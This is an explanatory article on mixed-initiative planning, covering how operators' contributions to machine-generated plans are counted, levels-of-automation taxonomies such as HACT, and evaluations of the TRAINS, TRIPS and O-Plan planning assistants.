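# Mixed-initiative planning systems and what humans contributed to machine-generated plans

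## What mixed-initiative planning is and how human contributions are counted

In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a computer program work on the same plan, and either can propose, change or reject parts of it. Here, "operator" means the person, whatever their profession, and "planner" means the program that generates or repairs plans. Serious interest in mixed-initiative planning dates from the 1990s, when NASA and the US defence research agency ARPA backed several projects. The fields that took it up include military logistics, manufacturing, transport and space missions.

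Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the term "mixed-initiative" to a 1970 work by Carbonell on a teaching program that kept up a dialogue with students, and they found that no consensus on its definition had emerged since. Marti Hearst's definition, in the introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, is typical. It says that each side contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time, which is closer to an aspiration than a description. Arthur Kirkpatrick, Bistra Dilkina and William Havens gave a stricter definition in the proceedings of the *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*, which Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan (2005) organised. It requires the operator and the system to interleave their contributions to a single problem and to contribute different things.

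Neither definition sets a minimum for the human share. On a generous reading, even a person who presses "accept" forty times in a row has interleaved contributions with a machine. We can therefore infer little about human influence from the label "mixed-initiative", and to find out what people added to a plan, we have to count their contributions in some way.

### How a planner works

Ghallab, Nau and Traverso define planning in *Automated Planning and Acting* as choosing and organising actions that can achieve a given objective. To do this, a program needs a model of the world. The classical model, which Nau (2025) sets out in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, has four parts: a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a function γ that gives the state resulting from an action, and a cost for each action. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be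 carried out, and effects, which change the state.

Nau's running example is a robot that carries containers between loading docks. To pick up a container, the robot must be empty and at the same dock as the container. Suppose the robot is at dock 3, the container is at dock 1, and the goal is for the robot to be at dock 3 with the container aboard. A plan is then a sequence of three actions: drive to dock 1, take the container, and drive back. In symbols, a plan π solves the problem if γ(s₀, π), the state it leads to from the starting state s₀, satisfies the goal.

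Usually many plans can achieve the same goals. Constraints such as a deadline or a limit on battery charge rule some of them out, and an objective function, the formula the planner uses to score plans, ranks the rest. The simplest objective function adds up the costs of a plan's actions, and the plan with the lowest total ranks first. A common, richer one gives each goal a reward and scores a plan by its total reward minus its total cost, which lets the planner drop a goal that would add more cost than reward.

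Finding the best plan is a search problem, and the number of possible plans grows quickly with each added step. If twenty actions are possible at every step, there are about ten trillion sequences of ten steps. Planners therefore rely on rules of thumb to skip most of them.

The classical model also makes strong assumptions: nothing changes except through the planner's own actions, every action has one predictable result, and the planner has complete information about the state of the world. Nau concedes in his slides that most real environments break these assumptions, which is tolerable when the resulting errors are rare and have minor consequences. An "optimal" plan is therefore optimal only for the model and the formula that somebody wrote.

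### Why people stayed in the process

The main argument for keeping operators is that the model leaves things out. Kirkpatrick and colleagues pointed out that a professional in the field will often know of constraints that are missing from the model, or preferences that nobody coded into the objective function. They explained that some facts are too specific to be worth representing in all their variations, others do not fit the modelling language, and some are so specialised that the modellers forget them until they see a "solution" that violates one. This last kind is hard to catch with a longer questionnaire at the start, because people remember the constraint only when they see the bad plan.

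Goals can be missing too. *Planning as an Iterative Process* (Smith, 2012) described the meetings at which scientists and engineers settled the next day's work for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers. They began without the clear list of goals that textbooks assume, unsure what was achievable or how much they valued one goal over another, and worked this out by proposing and examining options. Smith argued that planning systems should be used early in this process and should return several plans that differ in quality and kind, because at that stage nobody can give a formula for choosing the best one.

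*Help me make a dinner!* (Behnke, Leichtmann and colleagues, 2017) gives a smaller example. A planner is helping someone cook a three-course meal and proposes a cream sauce, which the cook does not want. The refusal does not determine whether the planner should switch to béchamel or to a sauce based on fond, which might mean a trip to the supermarket in the middle of cooking. Behnke and colleagues add that a person's preferences may contradict each other, may change, and may arise only during planning, so a long interview beforehand would not capture them.

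Responsibility is a separate reason to involve people in planning, and it would apply even if the model were perfect. *Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*, a paper on the I-Plan planner, rejects fully automated solutions for many situations in which human responsibility is paramount.

In their tutorial *Human-in-the-Loop Planning & Decision Support*, Kambhampati and Talamadupula (2015) recalled that at least some of the interest in the 1990s came from a need to use people as a "crutch" for planners that were then very inefficient. Operators had to help the program search. Planners became much faster over the following years, but interest in human involvement revived anyway. The increase in speed complicates the older evidence, because an operator who helped a slow planner search in 1995 may have supplied something that a later planner would have found alone.

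### Five kinds of contribution

The most important unit here is the alternative, a complete candidate plan that differs from the others in approach, not just in detail. Military staffs call it a course of action. An operator can add an alternative, change an existing one, or influence the outcome without doing either. The table distinguishes five kinds of contribution, with examples adapted from the fictitious island evacuation in Allen and Ferguson's *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning*.

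| Contribution | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and constraints | States what any plan must achieve or respect | Everyone must be off the island by ten o'clock |
| Origination | Introduces an alternative or a step that the planner had not proposed | Suggests buses when the planner has offered only helicopters |
| Modification | Changes, reorders or deletes something the planner proposed | Sends a truck to Abyss instead of Bath |
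| Choice among proposals | Picks one of several plans on offer | Takes the bus plan over the helicopter plan |
| Ratification | Accepts the planner's proposal unchanged | Approves the schedule on the screen |

Allen and Ferguson used a finer list of about a dozen operations, including introducing an objective, extending a solution, comparing options and rejecting one. In their experience with the prototype, operators most often specified or extended a solution by putting particular actions into the plan. By the definitions above, this is origination of steps, which need not involve a new alternative.

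Their list has no entry for accepting a plan as it stands. The system was meant to answer every remark with a modified plan, so an operator who moved on to the next remark tacitly accepted whatever parts of the plan that remark didn't address. Tacit acceptance is probably the most frequent human act in any such session, but a log of commands doesn't record it.

Classifying the other acts also takes judgment. Allen and Ferguson discuss the question "Can we use a helicopter to get the people from Abyss". If nobody has mentioned those people yet, the operator is introducing a goal. If a truck has just brought them to Abyss and they still need to travel on, the operator is extending the plan. If the plan already moves them on by truck, the operator is proposing a modification. When the case was unclear, their prototype preferred to treat the request as an extension, then as a modification, and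 as a new goal only as a last resort. Contribution counts taken from such a system's own records would reflect that preference.

### The measures, and one session counted several ways

Researchers can measure these contributions in a few ways. The originated share is the fraction of steps in the final plan, or of alternatives under consideration, that the operator introduced. The edit rate is the share of machine-proposed steps or plans that the operator changed, and the acceptance rate is the share the operator kept unchanged. The number of alternatives explored is how many distinct approaches the operator examined before choosing one.

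The last measure is simple but deserves attention. *Mixed-Initiative Planning for Space Exploration Missions* (2007) reports that human experts planning critical missions evaluate multiple alternatives and think through contingencies, even when they write down only a master plan and a "Plan B". *Representational Issues for Real-world Planning Systems*, a workshop summary from the research institute SRI, reports that users generally want more than one plan that meets their requirements. Showing the operator only one plan removes much of this work before any editing starts.

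If a planner proposes a ten-step plan and the operator rewords three steps, deletes another and adds two, the final plan has eleven steps.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Edit rate for wording | 3 in 10 |
| Edit rate including the deletion | 4 in 10 |
| Acceptance rate for steps | 6 in 10 |
| Originated share of the final plan | 2 in 11 |
| Edit rate for whole plans | 1 in 1 |
| Alternatives explored | 1 |
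| Alternatives originated | 0 |

All seven results are correct. A company selling the planner could truthfully report that the operator edited 100% of the plans, and a critic could report that the operator never proposed a different approach and wrote fewer than a fifth of the steps. Each step also counts equally, although one added step might be a reminder to check the weather and another might move the whole evacuation from road to sea.

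Comparisons between studies are even less reliable, because counting edited plans rather than edited steps can change the result by a factor of two or three for the same behaviour. Kirkpatrick and colleagues complained in 2005 that the field lacked both precise terms for its systems and clear metrics of progress.

### Why a count does not prove influence

The table leaves out constraints that the operator sets before planning begins. If the operator had told the planner to avoid a certain bridge, all ten steps would follow that instruction, but no line in the table would record it. An operator who sets the constraints well might have nothing left to edit. That person would look passive on every measure but could have determined the plan more than anyone who reworded steps afterwards.

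Edits can overstate what a person contributed. Rewording "drive to Delta" as "proceed to Delta by road" raises the edit rate without changing what anyone will do. The rate also depends on how much work an edit takes, as Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in the Loop*. They had 2,784 people check emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and included errors. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group made fewer corrections, so they let more errors through but also spoiled fewer correct figures. Checking a figure is a much smaller task than reviewing a plan, but there is no obvious reason why effort should matter less when edits are harder.

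In the same experiment, participants corrected 82% of the figures with a misspelling, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of those whose error concerned the definitions they had to satisfy. If operators treat plans similarly, even a respectable edit rate could reflect mostly surface repairs and leave mistaken premises uncorrected.

Acceptance is even harder to interpret. It may follow careful checking or reflect automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. The two look the same in a log. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, could tell them apart because the experiment included incorrect prompts. Students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid, and the experimenters told them that the aid could err and that their gauges were always accurate.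 On six occasions the aid recommended something that the other instruments contradicted. The students followed it 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed it.

Skitka calls these commission errors. Omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid fails to flag it, were also common. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unflagged events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Over all 100 events, however, the group with the aid gave more correct responses, 88.67 compared with 83.68. In planning, the counterpart of an omission error would be failing to consider a good alternative because the planner never displays it, which edit and acceptance rates could not reveal.

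Anchoring is a related effect, in which the first piece of information a person receives pulls later judgments towards it. It means that even heavy editing can leave a plan close to where the planner put it. To measure the pull, researchers need to know what the person would have thought without the machine, and Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, obtained that directly. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. A standard measure for such designs is the weight of advice:

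weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A score of 0 means the AI's advice changed nothing, and 1 means the expert adopted it completely. An expert who first estimated 40%, saw the AI's 60% and settled on 50% would score 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model based on the same idea of averaging, and found that the AI's figure carried nearly as much weight as the expert's first estimate. Performance generally improved with the AI, but the experts also abandoned correct judgments for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%.

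A high weight can be reasonable. If the advice is independent and well meant, moving halfway towards it is generally rational, and people typically move only about 30%. The 7% measures how often moving was a mistake, which required both a prior judgment and a known right answer. A planning study can get the prior judgment by asking operators to sketch a plan before they see the planner's. A known right answer is often unavailable, and no simple formula places two plans on one scale as the weight formula does with two percentages. Sketching first also changes the task, since operators who already have a plan may treat the planner's quite differently.

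## Theories of who proposes, who judges and who decides

Edit rates and originated shares describe a session after it has happened. Engineers also work out from a system's design, before it is used, which jobs fall to the operator and which to the machine. Several schemes for this have become standard, and they differ on whether coming up with alternatives is a separate job or part of making a decision.

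### The ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank proposed the best-known scheme, a scale of ten levels, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). They were writing about remotely controlled underwater vehicles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms. Kaber and Endsley explain in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997) that Sheridan and Verplank built the levels by assigning the functions "gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells" to either the person or the computer. Later authors reworded the scale, and the usual version now runs roughly as follows.

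| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the operator decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if the operator asks |
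| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the operator |

On this scale, every alternative above level 1 comes from the computer. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many alternatives it displays, which affects how many an operator explores, and levels 5 and above concern permission and reporting. The scale has no level for an operator who looks at the computer's three routes and thinks of a fourth. It also has none for an operator who writes the whole plan and asks the computer to check it, because level 1 rules out any help and at level 2 the computer supplies the options. Sheridan later found the scale too narrow, and complained that the public and many decision-makers were slow to realise that a task need not be given entirely to either the human or the computer.

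### Separating proposing from choosing

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a system might collect and sort all incoming reports itself and leave every decision to the operator. But the deciding stage includes both generating alternatives and choosing between them. It is partly automated whether the machine writes five plans for the operator to choose from or picks the best of five plans the operator wrote, even though the operator's role is reversed.

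Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, split control work into monitoring (reading displays to see what state the system is in), generating (formulating options or strategies), selecting (deciding on one of them) and implementing (carrying it out). The human, the computer or both can perform each function, which gives 81 possible combinations, and they named ten of these.

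| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
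| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The operator's part in generating options does not shrink steadily as the level number rises. At level 7 the computer produces all the options and the operator picks one, while at level 8 the operator helps produce the options and the computer picks. An operator who wants to contribute ideas is therefore better off at level 8. Whether level 8 is more automated than level 7 depends on whether generating options or choosing among them matters more.

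Some of these levels did not exist in working equipment. In *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, from a project for NASA, Kaber (1999) sorted the MD-11 airliner's automatic flight modes into the scheme and found that they often helped pilots only with implementing. Studying the higher levels required a hypothetical addition to the flight computer that would generate flight plans, evaluate plans (including the pilots' own) and choose the best.

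### An experiment on who generates the options

Endsley and Kaber tested all ten levels on thirty university students. Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper describes the simulation, in which boxes of different colours and sizes moved at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. Students received rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for letting them reach the deadline, but nothing for partly eliminating a box. Nobody could eliminate every box on the display, so the task required a strategy for choosing which to tackle. Devising that strategy was the generating function.

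Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the experimenters made the automation fail three times, for a minute each, and the student had to take over by hand. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times to test the student's situation awareness, asking what the student had noticed, what it meant and what would happen next.

Students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they devised the strategy alone and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer at levels 4, 5, 6 and 8, where person and computer generated strategies together. Endsley and Kaber report that performance was significantly worse with joint generation than when either the human or the computer generated strategies alone. The comparison is fairly clean because levels 3, 5 and 7 differ only in who generates the strategies.

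Who selected the strategy made much less difference to the score. Joint selection did not differ significantly from selection by the person or by the computer, although automating selection lowered the students' workload and improved their situation awareness. Automating implementation helped most during normal operation but made recovery harder when the automation failed.

Kaber and Endsley suggest that the generating role may have overloaded the students at the joint levels. Presumably the students had to think of a strategy and also take in the computer's while the boxes kept moving. The levels rank differently on the other performance measure, the number of boxes that slipped through. That number was highest under manual control and fell as automation rose, so a designer who cared mainly about missed boxes would have chosen a level above 3.

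This result is too narrow to settle whether joint planning works in general. Thirty students did four trials each, for a total of 120, or about a dozen per level if the experimenters divided them evenly. The task also gave people only seconds to think, whereas someone with an afternoon to plan an evacuation has time to read a second proposal and may learn something from it. But the result does count against the assumption that two sources of options must be better than one, since comparing them takes effort and the operator usually has to do it.

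### HACT: moderator, generator and decider

Cummings and Bruni (2010), in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems*, argue that degrees of collaboration are distinct from levels of automation. The human-automation collaboration taxonomy (HACT) puts this distinction into practice. It starts from the stages of Parasuraman and colleagues but expands the deciding stage into a loop, in which the operator can ask for more information or further analysis before anyone settles on a plan. Cummings and Bruni applied HACT to three interfaces for planning missile strikes.

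HACT has three roles. The moderator keeps the process moving and ensures that each phase takes place. The generator develops feasible solutions and begins to evaluate them. The decider makes the final selection and has veto power. A rater then scores each role from 2 (entirely human) to −2 (entirely machine).

| Rating | Moderator and generator | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Operator alone | Operator makes the final decision; machine cannot veto |
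| 1 | Both, but mostly the operator | Either can make the final decision; only the operator can veto |
| 0 | Both equally | Either can make the final decision; either can veto |
| −1 | Both, but mostly the machine | Either can make the final decision; only the machine can veto |
| −2 | Machine alone | Machine makes the final decision; operator cannot veto |

Two hypothetical systems for planning an evacuation divide the work differently. In the checking system, an operator writes the plan and presses a button when it is ready for inspection. The machine then lists problems, such as a truck assigned to two places at once, which the operator can fix or ignore. In the drafting system, the machine monitors the roads, decides when a new plan is needed, writes one and displays it. The operator can approve or reject the plan, which takes effect only if approved.

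| Role | Checking system | Drafting system |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | 2 | −2 |
| Generator | 1 | −2 |
| Decider | 2 | 2 |

The operator of the checking system gets 1 rather than 2 as generator because that role includes early evaluation, and the machine does some of it. The drafting system's operator gets 2 as decider, which is debatable. A stricter rater might give 1 because the machine supplies the only candidate, but the operator makes the final decision and the machine has no veto, which is the definition of 2.

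A single scale of final authority would rate these two systems the same, because both meet the common demand that a human make the final decision. Yet the operator writes the plan in the checking system and might only press a button in the drafting system. The ten-level scale separates them, but only because the drafting system is clearly level 5 and the checking system does not fit any level. If an engineer added a function to the drafting system that let the operator sketch a rival plan for the machine to complete, the system would stay at level 5, because the machine would still carry out its suggestion only after approval. Its HACT generator rating would move from −2 to −1, which at least reflects the operator's new ability to originate a plan.

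HACT has no separate role for judging, which it divides between the generator and the decider. As a result, the checking system gets the same generator rating, 1, as a system in which the machine originates a few of the steps. The decider role covers both choosing among five plans and approving the only one offered, and no role covers setting goals and constraints. If the checking machine refused to release any plan with an unresolved problem, it would have a veto while the operator still made the final decision, and none of the five definitions matches that arrangement.

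### The objection from interdependence

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich make a more basic objection, which applies to HACT as well as to the older levels of automation. They argue that levels describe how work is divided but miss interdependence, meaning what each side needs from the other to do its own part.

A system that checks plans might report only "invalid plan" and leave the operator to find the mistake, or it might identify which truck the plan needs in two places at once, and when. Both versions have the same division of labour and the same HACT ratings, but an operator using the first could easily give up on an unusual plan that needed only one repair. Similarly, approving a machine's draft means little if the operator cannot find out that the draft relies on a particular bridge being open.

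The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* sets out some conditions for this kind of teamwork. Each party should be able to predict what the other will do, both need enough shared knowledge of the situation to understand each other, and each must be able to redirect the other when priorities change. These conditions can conflict, since automation that adapts more readily to the operator may also become harder to predict.

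The main reply is that a scheme can be useful for comparing designs without capturing teamwork. In the experiment with the boxes, Endsley and Kaber needed such a scheme to hold monitoring, selecting and implementing constant and isolate the effect of who generates options. An analysis of interdependence is probably more helpful for improving a particular interface, but it produces a long list of needs specific to that interface, which is hard to compare with the list for another. The objection is strongest against people who treat a level as a full description of how a system works, including anyone who chooses a design by its level alone.

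Neither kind of analysis can establish whether people use the role that a design gives them. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to a paper by Kaber, agree with him that models of levels may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems of real ones. The sketching function in the drafting system would keep its generator rating of −1 even if every operator ignored the function and approved the machine's plans unchanged. In the experiment, a student at the joint levels could likewise have followed the computer's strategy every time, and the number of boxes eliminated would not have shown it.

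## Planning assistants of the 1990s and the evidence from their demonstrations

James Allen, George Ferguson and their colleagues at the University of Rochester built some of the best-documented planning assistants of the 1990s, first several systems called TRAINS and then a successor, TRIPS (the Rochester Interactive Planning System). Operators talked to them in ordinary English about moving trains, trucks and helicopters. In principle an operator could propose a route, reject one, or ask how long it would take. The group tested two versions on people who had never used them, which was more than many builders of such systems did.

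### How people planned with each other

The group first recorded people planning together. In *Towards Intelligent Collaborative Assistants*, Ferguson, Allen and colleagues describe two people talking over headsets about a transport problem, one as the user and the other as the system. The user might have to ship a tanker of orange juice to Avon. According to the University of Rochester's *Details on Annotated TRAINS dialogs*, both had maps of the railway, but the person playing the system had a more detailed one and acted as a planning assistant. Allen and Heeman (1995) published the collection as the *TRAINS Spoken Dialog Corpus*, which has 98 dialogues by 34 speakers on 20 tasks. It contains six and a half hours of speech and 5,900 turns, so the average dialogue had about sixty turns and lasted about four minutes.

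In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, Chu-Carroll and Brown partly break down who did what in TRAINS91, an earlier set of Rochester recordings. They labelled each of 1,042 turns by who held the "task initiative" and who held the "dialogue initiative". Task initiative belonged to the person directing how to do the job, by proposing actions. The person leading the conversation at that moment, for example by objecting to a proposal, had the dialogue initiative.

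The person with the problem, whom Chu-Carroll and Brown call the manager, held the task initiative in 1,001 turns, or 96%. The assistant held it in only 41 turns but led the conversation in 311, or 30%, in most cases without taking over the plan. Chu-Carroll and Brown give the example of a speaker who rejects a route through Dansville because another engine is already using that track. The objection could change the plan considerably, but it does not supply an alternative.

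Every turn had to be assigned to one person or the other, even if it contained only "okay", so the 96% is not the manager's share of all proposals. Three people who labelled a sample of the dialogues agreed poorly on task initiative (a kappa of 0.57, where 0.67 is the usual minimum for tentative conclusions). Chu-Carroll and Brown point out that kappa is unreliable when one label dominates, and that these dialogues are not representative of collaboration in general. The experimenters had given one person the role of assistant, which must explain some of the imbalance.

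A system that writes a plan and asks only for approval reverses this arrangement. The machine proposes the plan, and the operator gets the assistant's job of finding faults, often without the more detailed map that made the assistant good at it. Speakers in these dialogues also asked questions such as how far it was from Bath to Corning, which an operator with only an "approve" button cannot do. Chu-Carroll and Brown's labels do not separate suggesting options from comparing or evaluating them, so they cannot be used to measure how much of the talk an approval-only system would lose.

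### One exchange with TRAINS-95

The first TRAINS prototypes each centred on one or two dialogues, lightly edited from the transcripts. Ferguson and colleagues call the early system a "feasibility demonstration". TRAINS-95 was the first version that strangers could use. It displayed three trains on a map of cities in the eastern United States and Canada, and the operator had to get trains to three other cities by efficient routes.

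In one recorded session, the trains started at Detroit, Montreal and Albany, and the operator needed them at Milwaukee, Lexington and Washington. The operator first suggested a train from Detroit to Washington. The speech recogniser turned "take a train" into "see contain", which the system discarded as meaningless. It kept "from Detroit to Washington", treated it as a possible new goal, checked that there was an engine at Detroit, and accepted the goal. The route planner then failed because the journey needed more than four hops between cities, so the system asked the operator for a route.

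The operator suggested going via Toledo and Pittsburgh. The system filled in the rest and displayed a route through Scranton and Baltimore, with a warning that high winds there would add five hours.

The operator said no, and asked to go via Cincinnati. The speech recogniser transcribed "no" as "now" and missed the word "Cincinnati", so the sentence looked like approval followed by a request for the same journey. The system interpreted the request by elimination. It could not be an extension of the train's route, because in the current plan the train had already left Detroit, and it could not refer to a different train, because there was no other engine at Detroit. The system therefore treated it as a correction. It found no new constraint in the sentence, so it assumed that the operator wanted to avoid the two windy cities and planned a route around them. The operator accepted the new route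 and forgot about Cincinnati.

Within about a minute, the operator set a goal, came up with part of a route, tried to change the result and approved something else. A log of this session would probably show a successful correction, although the system never registered the city the operator proposed. The objection still improved the plan because it prompted the search for a route that avoided the delays.

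The operator also supplied intermediate cities for the other two trains, each time after the system had asked for help. The designers had deliberately made the route planner weak so that nobody could get good plans without interaction. It could not find routes longer than four hops unless the operator named a city on the way, and when it found several routes it picked one at random. This was a sensible way to test a conversation system, but it means that the suggestions operators originated in TRAINS-95 reflect the planner's handicap as much as their own ideas. A competent route finder would have made most of those suggestions unnecessary.

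The designers also had the system act on its best guess instead of asking what the operator meant. They thought people could more easily correct a poor plan than keep explaining a perfect one to a machine that misrecognized almost a third of their words. That policy depends on corrections working, and they turned out to be the weak point.

### What the two evaluations found

The Rochester group tested TRAINS-95 on sixteen students from undergraduate computer science courses. After a tutorial of less than three minutes and some practice, each student did five tasks, alternating between speech and keyboard for the first four and choosing freely for the last. Stent and Allen (1997), in *TRAINS-96 System Evaluation*, reused the five tasks to test a version of the system with realistic distances and travel times, which was also supposed to make routes easier to change.

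| | TRAINS-95 | TRAINS-96 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 students, all new to the system | 16 students and recent graduates, all new to the system |
| Sessions in the results | 80 | 64 |
| Goals not met | 7 | 17, not counting 5 crashes |
| Measure of plan quality | Travel time of the routes | Length of the routes |
| Result for plan quality | Similar with speech and keyboard | No significant differences between versions of the interface |
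| Count of who originated each route | None | None |

All seven failures with TRAINS-95 occurred in the 44 spoken sessions, a failure rate of about 16%. Speech was otherwise successful, and people needed only 68% of the time they took with the keyboard. In three of the failures, the student misunderstood what the system had done and stopped too early. In the other four, the system proposed an inefficient route, the student rejected it, and recognition errors turned the rejection into an acceptance. The system then treated the student's attempts to improve the route as additions to it, and the train overshot its destination. An acceptance rate based on the system's interpretation of those sessions would count proposals that the student had rejected as accepted.

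Changing a route was an even bigger problem in TRAINS-96. In seven of the seventeen failures, the participant had a plan that met all the goals, then spoiled it while trying to change a route. One person completed a task in two minutes and spent the next seven trying to change one of the routes. Stent and Allen mostly blame the components that managed the dialogue and the plan, though some participants confused the system by speaking unnaturally, and a bug that the team later fixed caused some of the trouble. People would ask for a change in five or six different ways, and the system would not make it. One participant complained of difficulty "convincing TRAINS to let me change routes" after noticing a better path.

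Counting only the successful edits would have made these operators look fairly satisfied with the machine's routes. A low edit rate can also mean that people tried to edit and failed, and those attempts don't appear in a record of final plans.

Stent and Allen also report that most participants tried to complete the task rather than find the best solution. This may be because the instructions told them to work quickly, although two of the five task cards asked for optimal routes.

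A sixth task, which Stent and Allen kept out of the main results, required more thought. Participants had to send as many of seven trains as possible to Scranton, with no route longer than 25 hours and no stretch of track in more than one route. Only two of the sixteen satisfied all the constraints. Very few asked how long a route was or how much time it would take, even though "How far is that route?" was among the practice sentences. Without asking, they could not know whether they had kept to the limit, and Stent and Allen attribute the successes to "pure luck". Most had simply not read the task carefully enough, but some had tried questions in earlier sessions without success and concluded that the system could not understand them. This smaller group is more interesting for interface design, because the system could in principle help people evaluate options and a few bad experiences had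 taught them not to ask.

Neither evaluation can establish whether collaboration produced better plans. That would require comparing the collaborative plans with those made by people alone and by the planner alone, and a planner that chose routes at random would have been easy to beat. The TRAINS-96 experiment was also too small for its purpose. It varied how tolerantly the system interpreted broken sentences and whether people could see the speech recogniser's output, and neither change had a statistically significant effect. Stent and Allen thought such an experiment needed at least 100 participants.

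### What TRIPS added

TRAINS-95 made little use of general-purpose planning software, partly because such software was too slow to keep up with a conversation. The system's builders instead wrote simpler methods specific to railway routes.

Faster computers would not have been enough, however. Allen and Ferguson argue that a traditional planner is unsuited to this kind of work because it takes a set of goals and returns a complete plan, while people add goals gradually, drop constraints and suggest pieces of a solution in no fixed order. A planner that computes a new optimum after every remark may also change parts of the plan that the operator had already settled, such as moving all the helicopters when asked to send one truck along the coast road. Allen and Ferguson therefore wanted each new constraint to change the plan as little as possible. They also wanted the planner to be able to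 check and extend plans that it could not have found itself, since otherwise the operator could not usefully contribute original ideas. They could accept a planner that sometimes missed a solution, as long as it and the operator could work towards one together.

TRIPS (Ferguson and Allen, 1998) moved from railways to the evacuation of an island before a hurricane. It keeps the plan at four levels: the objectives, an abstract plan, a concrete schedule (the "straw plan"), and a projection of the schedule's outcome. The operator usually sees the straw plan and reacts to it. TRIPS turns the reaction into a constraint at one of the higher levels and produces a new straw plan.

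TRIPS handles changes to a plan more systematically. If the operator says to send truck one to Abyss instead of Bath, TRIPS looks for a part of the plan in which truck one goes to Bath. It then checks whether Bath is part of the objective. If so, it changes the objective and plans again from there. If Bath is only part of the current way of achieving the objective, TRIPS deletes the actions that take the truck there, inserts the new destination and repairs the rest of the plan.

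TRIPS also let operators try out an alternative without adopting it. *Integrating Agent-Based Mixed-Initiative Control With An Existing Multi-Agent Planning System* (Burstein, Ferguson and Allen, 2003) includes a sample session in which the operator plans to move people by truck, and TRIPS estimates that this would take four hours and fifty minutes. The operator asks about going along the coast instead, but drops the idea when TRIPS estimates six hours and thirty-seven minutes. The operator originated an option, had it evaluated and rejected it for a good reason, but none of this would appear in the final plan, so an originated share based on that plan would not count it.

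Mark Burstein and Drew McDermott set out mixed-initiative planning as a research problem in 1996. Burstein later worked with Ferguson and Allen on a practical version of it, in which people have to work with software that was not designed for conversation. They connected TRIPS to a scheduler for US Air Force cargo flights in about three months. In their sample dialogue, the scheduler cannot place twelve shipments. The operator asks about one of them and learns that the C-5, a very large cargo aircraft, cannot land at the airport. The operator suggests a C-17, which needs less runway, and only one shipment remains unplaced. TRIPS explains that none of the available aircraft can fly non-stop from Alaska to Puerto Rico. The operator adds a stop at Charleston, and the scheduler places everything.

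The operator came up with both repairs, so they count as origination of steps. But the explanations had already narrowed the options greatly, and Burstein and colleagues list the natural response to each type of failure, such as bringing in an aircraft that can land on the runway when it is too short for the planned one. A machine that can diagnose a problem this precisely can almost propose the repair, so leaving that last step to the operator is partly the designer's choice.

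The evidence for TRIPS is thinner than for TRAINS. Allen and Ferguson state that untrained users could successfully develop plans with the prototype, but this does not show what those users contributed. The airlift system was a demonstration, and its builders selected the example dialogue. Neither provides a count of how much of the plan came from the user and how much from the system.

### O-Plan, ForMAT and PASSAT

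Three other designs gave the operator quite different jobs. Better evidence about professionals came later, from NASA's rover planner MAPGEN and from battle-planning tools.

O-Plan, from the University of Edinburgh, treated a plan as a set of constraints on what might happen. Tate's *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan* describes the operator and the system as "mutually constraining" a set of alternative partial plans, with neither in charge. Both work from a shared agenda of unresolved issues, and either can add an issue for the other to handle. If the operator chooses one of two trucks, O-Plan keeps the other as a separate alternative, so that a bad choice does not rule out a good plan. The operator can also make several provisional choices and abandon them together.

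As designed, this is one of the most equal arrangements of the period, but the demonstration in Drabble and Tate's *O-Plan Mixed Initiative Planning Capabilities and Protocols* used much less of it. The task was again an island evacuation. For each of three towns, the operator picked ground or air transport from a menu that O-Plan displayed. The operator also chose which of two ground vehicles to send to the first town. When two conditions later failed, the operator told O-Plan to resolve the failures itself. All of the operator's substantive decisions were therefore choices among proposals, and the script specified those choices in advance.

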